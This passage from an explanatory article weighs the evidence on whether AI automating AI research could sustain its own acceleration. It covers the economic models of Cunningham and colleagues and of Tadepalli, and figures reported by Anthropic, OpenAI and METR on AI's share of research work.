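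They doubt that the world is so rigid. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept building larger computers. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for different methods, as university laboratories already do. A deliberate search could then achieve more than past progress at fixed compute suggests. Epoch AI's reviewer is less optimistic and asks why nobody has already found such methods if they are easy to find.

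Growth in compute could also make new ideas available. Forethought imagines a separate pool of possible improvements at each level of compute, most of which would be useless or undetectable with less compute. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which works poorly on weak models, may be an example. If AI systems took over research when training runs used 10³² FLOP, they might find many methods that don't work at 10²⁷ FLOP. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to the methods available at that scale.

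The evidence that progress slows at fixed compute is stronger because it comes from experiments, while the idea that there are more new methods to find at larger scale is a conjecture. Both could be true, since the conjecture is about what happens after compute has grown a great deal. Progress could slow whenever compute stops growing, and new methods could appear whenever it grows again.

### If AI supplies the labour

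The threshold discussed so far is based on the assumption that AI can replace researchers completely. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how much a somewhat better model speeds up the research that leads to the next one. They multiply the return to research, r, by how much capability rises with efficiency and by how much research effort rises with capability. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

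They set r at 1 because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. Using models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. To keep the loop going, that gain must double research effort, which means about 15% more effort for each point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

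The measured response seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it appeared to be getting stronger.

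They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only labour. If labour counted for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, quadrupling labour would raise total effort only about 1.6 times, or 3% per point. However, the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it is inversely proportional to r. If r were 0.5, each index point would have to raise research effort by about 31%. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while inputs tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. Their conclusion therefore depends as much on the disputed rate of software progress as on how useful AI is to researchers.

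Spending offers another way to check the loop. On older estimates, one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. If running AI researchers accounted for a tenth of research spending, a point would add only 1.5–3% to research effort. For a point to add 15%, that share would have to be at least half. Companies don't publish the share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

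The loop can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose a training run has two parts that each cost $50, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that part by 90% lowers the total from $100 to $55. Making it free lowers the total to $50, so efficiency can at most double until someone improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a program can check the result quickly, such as making existing calculations run faster, and less with new architectures. They also think AI could get rapidly better at AI research without a similar acceleration in other work.

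Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, models this kind of bottleneck with two requirements. AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, and each chip has to do more of the automated work. If AI did 90% of the work and extra output on one task couldn't make up for a shortfall on another, people could concentrate on the remaining 10%, but output could rise at most tenfold, however cheap AI became. If AI took over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the fixed supply of chips would be spread over more work.

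Each requirement has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1. To estimate the return for the share of tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that research consists of short and long tasks in the same proportions as METR's longer test tasks, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. After removing the part of the trend he attributes to growing compute, he gets a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

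The return on efficiency is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. This is the share of simulations that produced an acceleration when he drew the inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that it isn't the probability of one. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, which it was in 80% of the simulations.

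The central value of 1.07 is an average of sources that disagree widely. The fall in the cost of running models at a fixed score suggests that efficiency grows by 3.2 times a year, which would give a return of 1.4. Gundlach's scale-independent architectural gains are only about 9% a year, which would give a return of 0.1. Tadepalli's model also omits experiment compute. If the second result of Whitfill and Wu is right, research could stall for lack of experiments even with both of Tadepalli's returns well above 1.

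### What AI companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company published only totals, so outsiders can't check individual categories.

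Tadepalli's formula suggests that if AI did 26% of the work entirely alone and tasks couldn't substitute for each other, total research output could rise by at most 35%. Under his middle assumption about substitution, output could at most slightly more than double. These limits ignore Claude's help with the rest of the work, though supervising Claude still takes up staff time.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. By OpenAI's measurements, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted the company's results on real research tasks as flat.

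Measures of activity tend to show larger gains than measures of results. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026, the estimated productivity gains were only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of the next research step with its staff's. Claude's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models, which suggests AI is improving at more than writing code.

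METR compared what AI agents and people achieved for the same money on the NanoGPT speedrun. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found the first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The published curve comes from a single run, and newer agents may get further. Still, the result shows why early, cheap improvements are poor evidence that AI could keep research going on its own.

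Evidence on the overall pace is mixed. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its own rate of progress, while METR estimated in November 2026 that the rate had about doubled. If METR is right, AI may have contributed a lot, but Anthropic was also gaining staff and chips. A doubled pace would not by itself mean that r is above 1. Showing that would require progress to keep accelerating after the growth in staff and chips stopped, and no leading company has run that test.
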